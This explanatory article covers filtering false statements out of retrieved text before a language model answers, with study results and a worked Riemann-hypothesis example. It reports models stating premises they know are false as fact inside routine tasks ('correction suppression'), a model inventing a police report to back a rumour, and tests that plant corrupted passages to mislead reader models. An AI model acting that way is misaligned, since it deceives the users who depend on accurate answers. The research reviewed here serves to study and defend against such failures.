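# Removing false statements from retrieved text before a language model reads it

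## What a truth filter is and why false context matters

A truth filter is a step in a question-answering system that deletes or corrects false statements in a text before a language model answers from it. Developers add one to systems that fetch documents automatically, from the web or a company's files, because nobody has checked those documents for errors and the model often repeats them. The filter is usually a language model too, and it sometimes deletes a true statement by mistake, occasionally the one that contained the answer.

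These systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Without documents, a language model answers from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stored in its parameters. That knowledge stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data ends. In RAG, a retriever searches a document collection or the web for passages that match the user's question, and the system places the best few in the model's input alongside the question. Those passages are called the retrieved context, and the model that answers from them is called the reader. The reader can answer questions about last week's news or a private contract without retraining, provided the right page is in the collection.

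Context and parametric knowledge sometimes disagree. For example, a passage may give one figure for the number of neurons in the human brain, while the model gives another when asked without the passage. This is called a knowledge conflict, as is a contradiction between two retrieved passages. There is no general rule for which side to believe. A passage newer than the training data is probably more reliable than parametric knowledge, and one from a careless web page probably isn't, but the two passages can look similar.

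### The filter and the reader as two steps

Write $q$ for the question, $x$ for the retrieved context and $a$ for the answer. Ordinary RAG has one step after retrieval:

$$a = \text{reader}(q, x)$$

A filter adds a step before it:

$$x' = \text{filter}(q, x), \qquad a = \text{reader}(q, x')$$

The reader receives $x'$ but not $x$, so if the filter removes a fact, the reader can supply it only from parametric knowledge. If the filter only deletes, every sentence in $x'$ comes from $x$, but a filter that also corrects can produce sentences that appear in no source. One model can do both the filtering and the reading, instructed first to clean the text and then to answer, but the filter and the reader then have the same gaps in their knowledge.

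A truth filter can err by deleting or altering a true sentence (a false removal) or by leaving a false sentence in (a missed error). It is easy to avoid either kind of error alone. A filter that returns $x$ unchanged makes no false removals. Returning an empty page avoids all missed errors, but the model must then answer from memory, as it would without RAG.

### Filtering for truth and filtering for relevance

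Most published "context filters" do relevance filtering, which removes text that doesn't help answer the question, whether or not the text is true.

An early example is FILCO, which works sentence by sentence. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained one model to select the useful part of the retrieved passages and another to answer from the selection, which is the two-step pipeline above. To train the selecting model they needed examples of good selections, and they made these from questions whose answers they already had. They tried three ways of scoring a sentence. The simplest checks whether the sentence contains the answer as a string of text. The next measures how many words the sentence shares with the answer or, in fact-checking tasks, with the claim under test. The last uses the answering model $M$ itself and compares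 the probability of the right answer $o$ with and without the candidate sentence $t$:

$$\frac{M(o \mid t, q)}{M(o \mid q)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the sentence makes the right answer more likely.

All three scores measure how useful a sentence is, not whether it is true. Wang and colleagues note that in fact-checking, if the claim being tested is wrong, picking the sentences that overlap with it most may reinforce the error. A similar problem should arise when FILCO is used without knowing the answer in advance, because the trained filter can then only select the kind of sentence that usually contains an answer. For a "when" question, a sentence with the wrong date fits that pattern as well as one with the right date.

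Relevance filtering is useful because passages that don't support the answer can make a model less accurate. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to remove "noise" from RAG, reports a small experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 500 questions. Without any passages, the model matched the reference answer 23.6% of the time. With only noise passages, which a retriever had fetched but which did not support the answer, it matched 8.0% of the time. With one good passage among nine noisy ones, it reached 26.6% at best, barely better than with no retrieval. The survey describes sentence-level context filtering as the removal of "non-supporting content" and covers conflicts between sources under a separate heading, with separate methods. Someone choosing a filter should therefore check what it scores rather than rely on its name.

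A relevance filter keeps a false sentence if it is about exactly what the user asked. A truth filter removes that sentence, but it keeps true sentences that are beside the point, which a relevance filter would remove.

### How often false context displaces a right answer

MisleadQA, a dataset from October 2026, measures the harm that each of two kinds of misleading text does. Its makers are a different group from FILCO's. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each tied to a particular entity, time or place, which they call its scope. One question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. Every question has five options, one of which is "Insufficient information", and comes with three short contexts:

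- The gold context gives the right value for the right date.
- The true but out-of-scope context gives the correct minimum wage for another date, say 1 January 2016.
- The false in-scope context asserts that the 2016 figure was the wage in 2015. Wang and colleagues made it from the gold context by swapping the answer and leaving every other word alone.

The out-of-scope text and the false text thus point to the same wrong option, the "lure". Six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters answered every question with no context, with each context alone, and with the gold context plus one of the misleading ones. The main figures cover only the questions that a model got right with no context (388 to 512, depending on the model), so when a model switches to the lure, the added text is the likely cause.

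| Misleading context | Chose the lure, misleading context alone | Chose the lure, gold context also present |
|---|---|---|
| True but out of scope | 29.26% | 0.91% |
| False and in scope | 75.38% | 21.01% |

A single false sentence displaced a correct answer three times out of four. Larger models were no more resistant in Qwen3, the only family with several sizes. The rate was 64% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 14-billion one and 85% for the 32-billion one, though the comparison is rough because each model had its own set of questions. One model, OLMo 2 13B, greatly raises the out-of-scope average because it was misled 73% of the time. Without it, the average is 20.55%.

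Every out-of-scope statement in MisleadQA is true, so a perfect truth filter would keep them all and would not prevent the errors they cause. A relevance filter, by contrast, can let through false statements that are in scope. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues asked the same models whether each context applied to the question, regardless of its truth. The models judged the false in-scope text applicable 96% of the time, which is correct but does not help catch the falsehood. They recognised the out-of-scope text as inapplicable only 62% of the time.

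The second column of the table shows the results when retrieval also finds a good passage. The gold context almost eliminates the effect of the out-of-scope text, because the two don't contradict each other. It helps less against the false text, and how much it helps depends on the order. Models chose the lure 3.91% of the time when the gold context came first and 38.10% when the false one did. The contexts followed the question in the prompt, so the first passage was also the nearest to the question, and the experiment can't separate the effect of being first from the effect of being nearest. Either way, a RAG system that lists passages in search order is vulnerable whenever a false page ranks above a correct one.

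Telling models to be careful did not fix this. Wang and colleagues instructed them to answer only from context that applied to the question, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to abstain if applicable context was missing or conflicting. Given only false in-scope text, models still chose the lure 69% of the time, as the instruction required, since they had no other applicable text. The instruction also lowered accuracy on the gold context alone from 98.68% to 91.26%.

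These rates may not hold for stronger models, because Wang and colleagues tested no large proprietary models and turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it. Each context was a single claim, and the model had to reply with one letter. The 75% shows how readily small models defer to a sentence in their context, but it doesn't estimate the error rate of a deployed system.

Tests with free-form answers and mixed evidence are closer to ordinary use. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B three passages for each. Clean passages came from Wikipedia. A language model wrote the false ones, instructed to contradict the correct answer in a confident, encyclopedic tone. The prompt instructed GPT-4o and Llama to use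 the most reliable information if passages conflicted. Yigit-Sert then computed a "parametric override rate", which is the share of questions answered correctly without passages that the model got wrong once it had them.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The rates climb as false passages replace clean ones (Llama's dip in the last row amounts to about one question). But the top row shows that GPT-4o also lost answers with clean passages. It answered 74 questions correctly from memory, then lost 28 of them after reading three passages with no planted errors. With three false passages, it lost 42. The difference is only 14 answers, so even a perfect truth filter would leave the other 28 lost. Yigit-Sert suggests that the clean passages, which an automatic search had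 picked and a script had cut to three or four sentences, were sometimes noisy or incomplete. The exact sizes deserve little weight because the test used 100 questions, two older models and hand grading, but the top row is still a reason not to expect a truth filter to fix a poor retriever.

False passages also made wrong answers sound more assertive. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and wrong answers after three false passages scored about 1.6 points higher than wrong answers after clean ones. In one case, a model's answer for the number of neurons in the human brain changed from about 86 billion to 97 billion after it read two false passages and one clean one. The new answer was worded just as assertively, so a user who relies on hesitant wording to spot errors would have had no warning.

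Both studies count only questions that the model could already answer. That is the right choice for measuring harm, but it makes truth filters look more useful than they are. A filter with the same parametric knowledge as the reader model is most likely to spot a false sentence on these questions, which the model could answer without retrieval. People build RAG systems for questions where the model's knowledge is missing or out of date.

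### The Riemann passage

A constructed example shows what can go wrong there. A user asks whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, is still an open problem. The retriever returns five sentences:

1. Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859.
2. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers.
3. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.
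4. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $10 million for a proof.
5. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of an AI model.

Sentences 1 to 3 are standard background, also given in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). Sentence 4 is false because the prize is $1 million. The Clay Mathematics Institute set up a $7 million fund, split equally among seven problems.

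Sentence 5 is true and contains the answer. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model for the proof. He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. Forshaw reports that in early December the institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

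A filter with current knowledge deletes sentence 4 and keeps the other four. The reader finds sentence 5 and answers that the problem is no longer open. It would have given the same answer with sentence 4 still there, because the user didn't ask about the money.

Now take a filter whose knowledge stops in the late summer of 2026. The hypothesis was open then. The training data might even include an article from that August by Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, whose headline denies something very close to sentence 5. Such a filter has grounds to reject sentence 4, because $10 million contradicts the figure it learned, and the same kind of grounds to reject sentence 5. If it deletes both, the reader receives this:

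> Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

The remaining text contains no false statements, but the filter will probably cause a reader with an equally old cutoff to wrongly answer that the hypothesis is still open.

Sentence-by-sentence scoring doesn't show this. The outdated filter judged four of the five sentences correctly, removing the false one but also a true one. A filter that did nothing would also have judged four correctly, missing only the false one. Both score 80%, yet the unfiltered passage leads to the right answer and the filtered one to the wrong answer.

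To a model with old knowledge, sentence 5 has the same form as the false in-scope text in MisleadQA, because both directly address the user's question and contradict what the model learned in training. The readers in that experiment followed such claims three times out of four. Accepting a claim that contradicts training does harm when the claim is false, but RAG can't deliver news without it. A filter that checks text only against its own memory will tend to remove both errors and news. To tell them apart, it needs other evidence, such as the page's date, its publisher or a second document that reports the same event.

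## How a filter decides that a sentence is false

A filter can only judge a claim that makes sense on its own. "She won it on 20 January" cannot be checked until someone supplies the player, the tournament and the year. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, filled in such details by hand for 1,337 claims from AI-written news stories. An automatic filter has to do this itself, and its mistakes at this stage add to the error rates below.

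A filter can check a claim against the model's memory, the other retrieved passages, or a fresh search. It can also judge the claim by the reputation of its source or by patterns that a classifier learned from labelled examples. Filters often combine these methods, because a language model that receives search results still has its memory and may rely on either.

### The model's memory

Checking a sentence against the model's memory takes the least compute, since it needs only one prompt and no extra documents. It works best for stable, widely published facts. When Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge 697 claims from their dataset without search, it failed to give a correct verdict with correct reasoning on 39% of the claims from national or international stories and 80% of those from local ones. Most of these failures were abstentions, which do less harm than wrong verdicts. Claims in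 a company's internal documents are probably even harder to check this way than local news, since few of those documents appear in any training data.

Memory is also weak on recent events. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, asked seven models to label claims as true or false, with "Unknown" as a permitted answer. They then compared the results on claims from before 2024 with those on claims from 2025. Four of the models show the range:

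| Model | F1, before 2024 | F1, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.07% | 48.74% | 7.53% | 29.00% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.92% | 45.40% | 8.30% | 29.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.39% | 48.54% | 10.81% | 29.25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.91% | 64.36% | 5.59% | 9.00% |

The scores are macro F1, which averages how well a model identifies true claims and how well it identifies false ones. (The text of *RealFactBench* calls GPT-4o's two scores accuracy.) Yang and colleagues also give the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. GPT-4o's coefficient fell from 0.405 to −0.022 on the 2025 claims, so its verdicts on them were no better than guesses. It answered "Unknown" nearly four times as often on these claims, but still gave a verdict on 71% of them.

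Yang and colleagues used the same two periods for every model, so a later cutoff may explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead split about 20,000 Chinese claims at each model's own cutoff and found a smaller drop. Average accuracy fell from 77.3% to 70.4%, and GPT-4o's fell from 86.2% to 76.2%. Newer models have later cutoffs, but each is still out of date about events after its cutoff.

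Models can present outdated knowledge as if it were current. When Guo and colleagues gave each model 200 time-sensitive claims, 75% of the explanations contradicted the facts, mainly for this reason. Models also invented support for false claims. One model accepted a rumour that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people and cited a police report to confirm it, although the police had found that no such case occurred.

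Rephrasing a claim as a question takes almost no effort and can reduce how often a model invents facts when checking it. Guo and colleagues took claims that had led to errors and turned them into questions, so that the model had to investigate them instead of responding to assertions. The rate of invented facts in GPT-4o's explanations fell to 14%. However, some improvement was likely on any second attempt because the claims had already led to errors, and the study measured the explanations rather than the verdicts.

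A weak filter can delete too much or too little. Guo and colleagues write that small models labelled most claims as misinformation, but their scores suggest that at least one model labelled most claims as genuine. In their culture category, which contained 1,246 genuine claims and 323 false ones, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 82.75% accuracy with an F1 of 27.57%. Those figures are consistent with the model catching about 52 false claims, missing 271 and rejecting almost no genuine ones, so a filter built on it would leave most false claims in the text.

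### Agreement among the retrieved passages

A filter can also compare the retrieved passages and reject any statement that most of them contradict. This method needs several passages on the same point, and it catches isolated errors, such as a wrong date on one page out of five.

It works only if the passages err independently. Suppose each of three passages is right with probability 0.8. If their errors are independent, at least two are right with probability

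$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If all three passages copied the same source, they are right or wrong together, so the probability stays at 0.8 even though the vote looks like confirmation. Retrieval makes a shared source more likely, because passages that closely match the question often closely match each other.

With news, what most pages say is often out of date. The day after a famous problem is solved, most pages about it still call it unsolved. But language models don't simply count pages. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini the correct pages along with varying numbers of outdated ones, with a date on every page. The number of outdated pages made no significant difference to the model's accuracy. Adding an explicit majority vote to such a model could therefore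 make it worse on news.

### A fresh search

A filter can search for evidence instead of relying on outdated training data. It turns each claim into a query and judges the claim by the results. This requires at least one search per claim, but it can catch errors about events after the training cutoff if somebody has published the facts.

Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to five search results for each of the same 697 claims. The share of claims with no verdict fell from 45% to 16%, and GPT-4o correctly rejected 72% of the false claims, up from 39%. But it also rejected 24 of the 165 true claims (15%), compared with 4 (2.4%) without search. A filter acting on these verdicts would have deleted about one true sentence in seven. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts with search to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing.

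A search that returns nothing is especially risky. This happened for 114 claims, and GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. Yao and colleagues suggest that an empty list of results in the prompt acts as a hint that the claim is false. The guesses were mostly right, but 76% of the claims in this dataset were false. In ordinary documents, where most sentences are true, a filter that guessed the same way would delete anything that only one page reports.

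*RealFactBench* reports more favorable results for search, but its design can't show how often search overturns a correct verdict. To save money, Yang and colleagues searched only for claims that a model had first judged wrongly. With search, GPT-4o corrected its verdict on 53% of these claims and Moonshot-V1 on 60%.

A model may stick to the verdict it reached from memory even when it is given good evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for this. They collected 3,995 true claims about events after the models' cutoffs, kept only cases where a model had called the claim false from memory, and then supplied correct evidence. In a separate test, they showed models falsified evidence about older claims the models had judged correctly. The last column below is calculated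 from their before-and-after rates.

| Model | Recent true claims still rejected despite correct evidence | Correct verdicts reversed by false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 69% |

A filter built on Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have deleted nearly three quarters of the news it had first rejected, even with a correct source in its input. Llama 3 8B accepted almost all the news, but false evidence misled it more often than any other model. Overall accuracy does not show these differences. Qwen3 32B was the most accurate from memory on the older claims, at 88%, but it abandoned about half of those correct verdicts when it saw false evidence. Size seems to help within a model family. The 70-billion-parameter version of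 Llama 3 balanced the risk of rejecting true news against the risk of being misled by false evidence much better than the 8-billion-parameter version.

Sun and colleagues also tried to choose between memory and evidence automatically, by checking which gives steadier verdicts. They ask the model for a verdict several times (five in the main test) and record the probability $p$ that it assigns to "true" each time. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the instability of the verdict is

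$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar{p}) - \overline{H(p)}$$

where the first term is the entropy of the average probability and the second is the average of the separate entropies. If the runs agree, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. The method computes the score with and without the evidence, and it uses the verdict from memory only if that was steadier by a set margin. Across six models and equal amounts of correct and incorrect evidence, accuracy came to between 57% and 63%, where a coin toss would score 50%. A likely reason for the modest result is that an outdated belief can be perfectly steady. Among the recent true claims that GPT-4o mini rejected from memory, it had given the same wrong verdict in every run for 86%.

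Newer models with built-in search do better, but conflicting pages still mislead them. Hu and colleagues asked a range of models 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%. To explain the remaining failures, they reran the questions with only the correct pages, then with the other search results added back. The main problem was that models could answer from the correct pages alone but went wrong when the other pages were present. A filter that searches must also choose between pages that disagree.

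### Sources, dates and official records

A filter can judge the page instead of the sentence. It then needs the page's address, publisher or date, which some systems discard when they cut documents into passages. Checking the source's reputation can catch a false claim on a subject that the model's training data didn't cover. This method fails when a reputable publisher makes a mistake or leaves an old page online, and it counts against an obscure site that is the first to report something true.

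Models already rely heavily on information such as a page's address and date. In a controlled test, Hu and colleagues mixed correct pages with outdated ones, pages on a slightly different question, old pages with new dates, and pages containing invented facts. The doctored pages had suspicious addresses such as totally-real-news.info. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly from the correct pages alone, 43.1% from the mixture, and 34.0% from the mixture with addresses hidden. When Hu and colleagues swapped the addresses of correct and misleading pages but left the text unchanged, accuracy fell by 23.6 percentage points. Swapping dates when the only misleading pages were outdated ones lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Real unreliable sites seldom have such obvious names, so visible addresses probably help less in practice.

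Hu and colleagues also had each model judge every page's relevance and reliability before answering. When the models could see the pages' addresses, the same filtering instructions raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on the mixture from 43.1% to 57.6% but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 34.8% to 19.8%.

An official record may be safer to rely on than reputation, but it can have gaps. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models can tell that a document is out of date, and what happens when the record is incomplete. They took 48 internet standards that later standards had replaced and wrote answers that wrongly cited the old ones. They gave four models these answers to check, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new standards, after removing any sentence in the abstracts that revealed the replacement.

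When given a line from the correct record, every model caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, as a simple lookup would. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 of the old standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 errors each model caught.

| Model | Both texts, no record | Texts and incomplete record | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
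|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every model did worse on these cases when given the record, even though the texts alone had been enough for most of them. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped the models catch only a few of the false statements that the record had caused them to miss.

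The warning worked for three of the models, but it also brought back their false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 correct answers citing standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of these with the incomplete record and 8 with the warning, the same number as with the texts alone. The models seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record. In every case they wrongly flagged without a record, the cited standard had nearly the same title as the newer document, so they may have been treating similar titles as a sign of replacement. The ranking of the models is uncertain because each comparison had only 24 cases, but a second random set of deletions produced the same drop in all four.

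A filter should therefore not treat a missing database entry as evidence that nothing has changed. The prompt should present the entry as missing information or leave it out.

### Trained classifiers

A developer can also train a classifier on passages labelled as correct or corrupted. An early method of this kind, Discern and Answer, allows a direct comparison with prompting. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, corrupted passages by replacing the right answer with another name of the same type, for example one basketball player with another. They added a small classifier to FiD, a question-answering model that encodes each passage separately, and trained the two together by minimising

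$$L = L_{qa} + L_{bce} + L_{contra}$$

The loss terms penalise wrong answers, wrong labels on individual passages, and failures to separate corrupted passages from original ones retrieved for the same question. The comparison method prompts GPT-3.5 to pick out the corrupted passages.

At a corruption level of 25%, 96% of the passages that the trained classifier flagged were corrupted, and it found 65% of all the corrupted ones. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 32% and 51%, so about two thirds of the passages it flagged were uncorrupted. Hong and colleagues then used GPT-4 to write subtler corruptions. After retraining on similar text from GPT-3.5, the classifier reached 97% and 63%. Only 26% of the passages that GPT-3.5 flagged were corrupted, about what random flagging would achieve.

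GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about prompting today. The trained classifier may have achieved its high precision by learning to recognise edits rather than falsehoods. In 27.5% of the name swaps that Hong and colleagues examined, the new name clashed with the surrounding text. For example, one passage named Patrick Denham as the founder of Victoria's Secret but still gave his wife the real founder's surname, Raymond. The classifier also needed training on both kinds of corruption to handle both well. A classifier trained on artificial errors could easily miss an honest mistake or an old population figure, because neither leaves traces of editing.

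### Correction suppression

A model can have good grounds for judging a statement false and still let it pass. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this correction suppression in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to describe the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, and the model pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. They then put the same request inside a routine task, a literature review in formal prose and LaTeX, and told the model to include only what they had outlined. The model then described the 2008 debut as fact.

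Chen and colleagues repeated this with 300 false premises and eight models. When asked directly, the models corrected between 80% and 99% of the premises. The suppression rate is the share of those corrected premises that the model then accepted in a routine task. It ranged from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1, and was 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These rates overstate the risk in any single request because a premise counted as suppressed if the model accepted it in any one of up to ten task prompts, and the prompts discouraged extra comment. In a separate test that combined all the prompt components, GPT-5.1 stated the falsehood as fact for 30% of the premises and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 4%. When Chen and colleagues added the components one at a time, a mild instruction to stick to the task raised the rate by an average of 10.1 percentage points across six models, a length limit raised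 it by 8.9, and information about the user's background raised it by 0.4.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues compared the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B on 134 false premises that it corrected when asked directly but accepted in a task. The model represented the false words almost identically in the two settings and assigned them about the same low probability. In the task setting, however, its early layers gave the false claim only about 60% as much attention. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model detects the error but that the task shifts its response towards compliance. The similar representations are weaker evidence for this than they suggest, since the same words would produce similar activity whether or not the model detected an error. Stronger evidence is that they could restore corrections without adding any facts. When they added the average difference in activity between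 the two settings to a middle layer, the model corrected 58% of the premises it had accepted.

The experiment used false premises in users' requests, not errors in retrieved documents, so it does not measure how often filters catch errors. But a prompt like "clean up this text, keep it under 100 words, no commentary" contains the components that suppressed correction most. It is probably safer to have the model judge the claims in a separate step, with no other task, and to edit the text afterwards. This is also a reason not to ask one model to remove errors and answer the question in a single prompt.

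### Two kinds of verdict on the Riemann passage

The form of the verdict also matters, as the passage about the Riemann hypothesis shows. The false sentence about a $10 million prize and the true one about a proof in November both caused problems for the filter whose knowledge stops in late summer 2026.

If the prompt asks whether each sentence agrees with what the model knows, both fail, as they did earlier.

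Suppose instead that the filter may reject a sentence only if it can cite evidence that contradicts the sentence and applies to the date in question. It still rejects the prize sentence, because the known prize of $1 million contradicts it. But it can't reject the proof sentence, because a problem that was open in August can be solved in November. From memory, the filter can conclude only "cannot tell", which is a reason to search.

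The search might return the news reports and the certification by the Lean and Mathlib communities, which support the sentence. It might also return the August article denying an earlier rumour of a proof, but that article is too old to count. A list of Millennium Prizes already awarded would be more misleading, because it would correctly leave out the Riemann hypothesis, whose prize was still undecided. A filter that treated the omission as a denial would make the same mistake as the models with the incomplete record of standards.

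This rule makes it harder to reject invented news. If a page reports an event from last week that never happened, memory can't contradict it and a search may find nothing. The filter then has to keep or delete the sentence without evidence either way.

### Sentences with no simple truth value

Many sentences in real documents can't be labeled simply true or false. Yao and colleagues excluded vague ones, such as a remark that a tennis player had a great match, because nobody could check them. A filter in use has to handle these sentences too, so it needs a verdict such as "not checkable". It should normally leave opinions in the text, but an opinion can contain a checkable claim. For example, "the disappointing 2019 sequel" gives the wrong year if the film came out in 2018.

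Two legitimate population estimates for a city may differ because one includes the suburbs, so a filter that has learned only one has no grounds to reject the other. Words like "about" and "no conclusive evidence" are part of a claim, but models sometimes ignore them. Guo and colleagues found that some models interpreted a statement that there is no conclusive evidence that smartphones cause brain cancer as a claim that smartphones do cause it. Misread qualifiers and negations caused over 60% of the 362 errors in which a model's explanation contradicted the text it was checking.

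A sentence that reports a false claim needs a different check. "A viral post claims that a butcher killed 12 people" is true if the post exists, even though the murders never happened. The filter should judge whether the post made the claim, and keep any denial that follows attached to it. If it deletes the first sentence of a fact-check because the rumour is false, "no such case" in the next sentence, "Police found no such case", no longer refers to anything. A reported claim without a denial is harder to handle, because the sentence is true but the reader model may take the claim as fact.

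Other claims are true only at a certain time, like the out-of-scope minimum wage in MisleadQA. The filter should check whether the sentence was true on the date it refers to, which may differ from both today's date and the date in the question. Strong models can do this when the dates are explicit. Shah and colleagues included 48 answers that correctly cited an old standard for a date before its replacement existed. Working from the texts alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B did not call any of these citations outdated, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly called three outdated. In an earlier pilot, a 32-billion-parameter open model flagged almost every old citation, whatever its date.

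## Deleting, correcting or rewriting the text

Once a filter has labeled a sentence false, it can drop the whole passage, delete the sentence, correct the false detail or rewrite the passage. A wrong label does more harm with some of these methods than with others, and some can damage the text even when every label is right.

| Operation | What it can lose | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole passage | Every true sentence in the passage | Nothing |
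| Delete numbered sentences by code | Misjudged true sentences, and the meaning of sentences that depended on a deleted one | No new words, though a remaining sentence can take on a new meaning |
| Replace a false detail | The original detail, which may have been right | A wrong detail that seems to come from the source |
| Write the passage out again | Any detail in the passage | Any statement, including changes to sentences that the filter had accepted |

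### Dropping the whole passage

The filter checks each retrieved passage, and if it finds a false statement, code leaves that passage out of the reader's input. The other passages stay exactly as published. This makes sense for a fabricated page, since one invented claim is a reason to distrust the rest.

For ordinary pages with ordinary mistakes, it is wasteful, and small error rates add up. Suppose that a filter wrongly rejects 5% of true sentences and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that it drops a ten-sentence passage containing no errors at all is

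$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

GPT-4o with search rejected 15% of true claims in the test by Yao and colleagues, and at that rate the chance would be 80%. A developer can require two or three false statements before the code drops a passage, but then a passage with only one false statement reaches the model unchanged.

Even a filter with current knowledge loses the answer in the Riemann passage this way. It correctly rejects the sentence about the $10 million prize, but doing so also removes the report of the proof. Unless another passage reports the proof, the reader has to answer from memory.

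### Deleting numbered sentences

Deletion by code takes three steps:

1. Code splits the passage into sentences and numbers them.
2. The model reads the numbered text and returns only the numbers of the false sentences.
3. Code removes those sentences and joins up the rest.

The reader sees nothing the model wrote, so this operation can't introduce an invented fact. For the Riemann passage, a filter with current knowledge returns "4", and the outdated filter returns "4, 5".

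Deletion can still change the meaning of the sentences around the gap. Suppose the passage had a sixth sentence: "He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean." The outdated filter deletes sentence 5 but has no grounds to reject sentence 6. "He" now seems to refer to Bernhard Riemann, who died in 1866, because no one else is left in the passage.

Deletion can also remove a rebuttal and leave the myth. Suppose a page reads, "In August, people online claimed that an Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It had not." A filter with information about the November proof might judge the second sentence false and delete it, making the August rumour read as fact. Deletion can remove qualifications just as easily. If a page reports that a drug cut deaths by 30%, and the next sentence limits the effect to patients over 65, deleting the second sentence makes the first seem to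 apply to everyone.

Code can catch some of these cases by looking for words such as "he", "it", "this" or "however" at the start of a deleted sentence or of the sentence after it. It can then delete or restore both sentences together. This check would catch the first two examples but not the third.

The model also needs a clear way to express a deletion. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) tested a similar method for fixing errors in AI-drafted scientific papers. The model sees numbered lines and returns a range of lines with replacement text. Code makes the change, but undoes it if the document no longer compiles or if it contains a citation or experimental figure that is missing from the project's records. When Qwen3.7-Plus proposed the edits, 25% of 192 attempts failed, almost all because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format didn't allow. A one-line instruction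 to comment the line out instead fixed this. In the first run, eight of the 144 accepted edits failed to preserve an unrelated sentence, so restricting a model to a range of lines doesn't fully protect the rest of a document.

PatchWrite is part of Solus, a writing product where Yang works. When an edit fails, PatchWrite has the model rewrite the whole section. A truth filter should avoid that fallback, because a formatting mistake would then trigger the riskiest of the four operations. It is safer to pass the original text through and log a warning.

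### Replacing a false detail

Correcting a sentence in place changes only the part that is wrong. In the Riemann passage, correcting the $10 million prize gives the best result of any operation, since all five sentences remain and all are true. But the filter has to find the right value as well as recognise the wrong one, and whatever it writes will look like part of the source.

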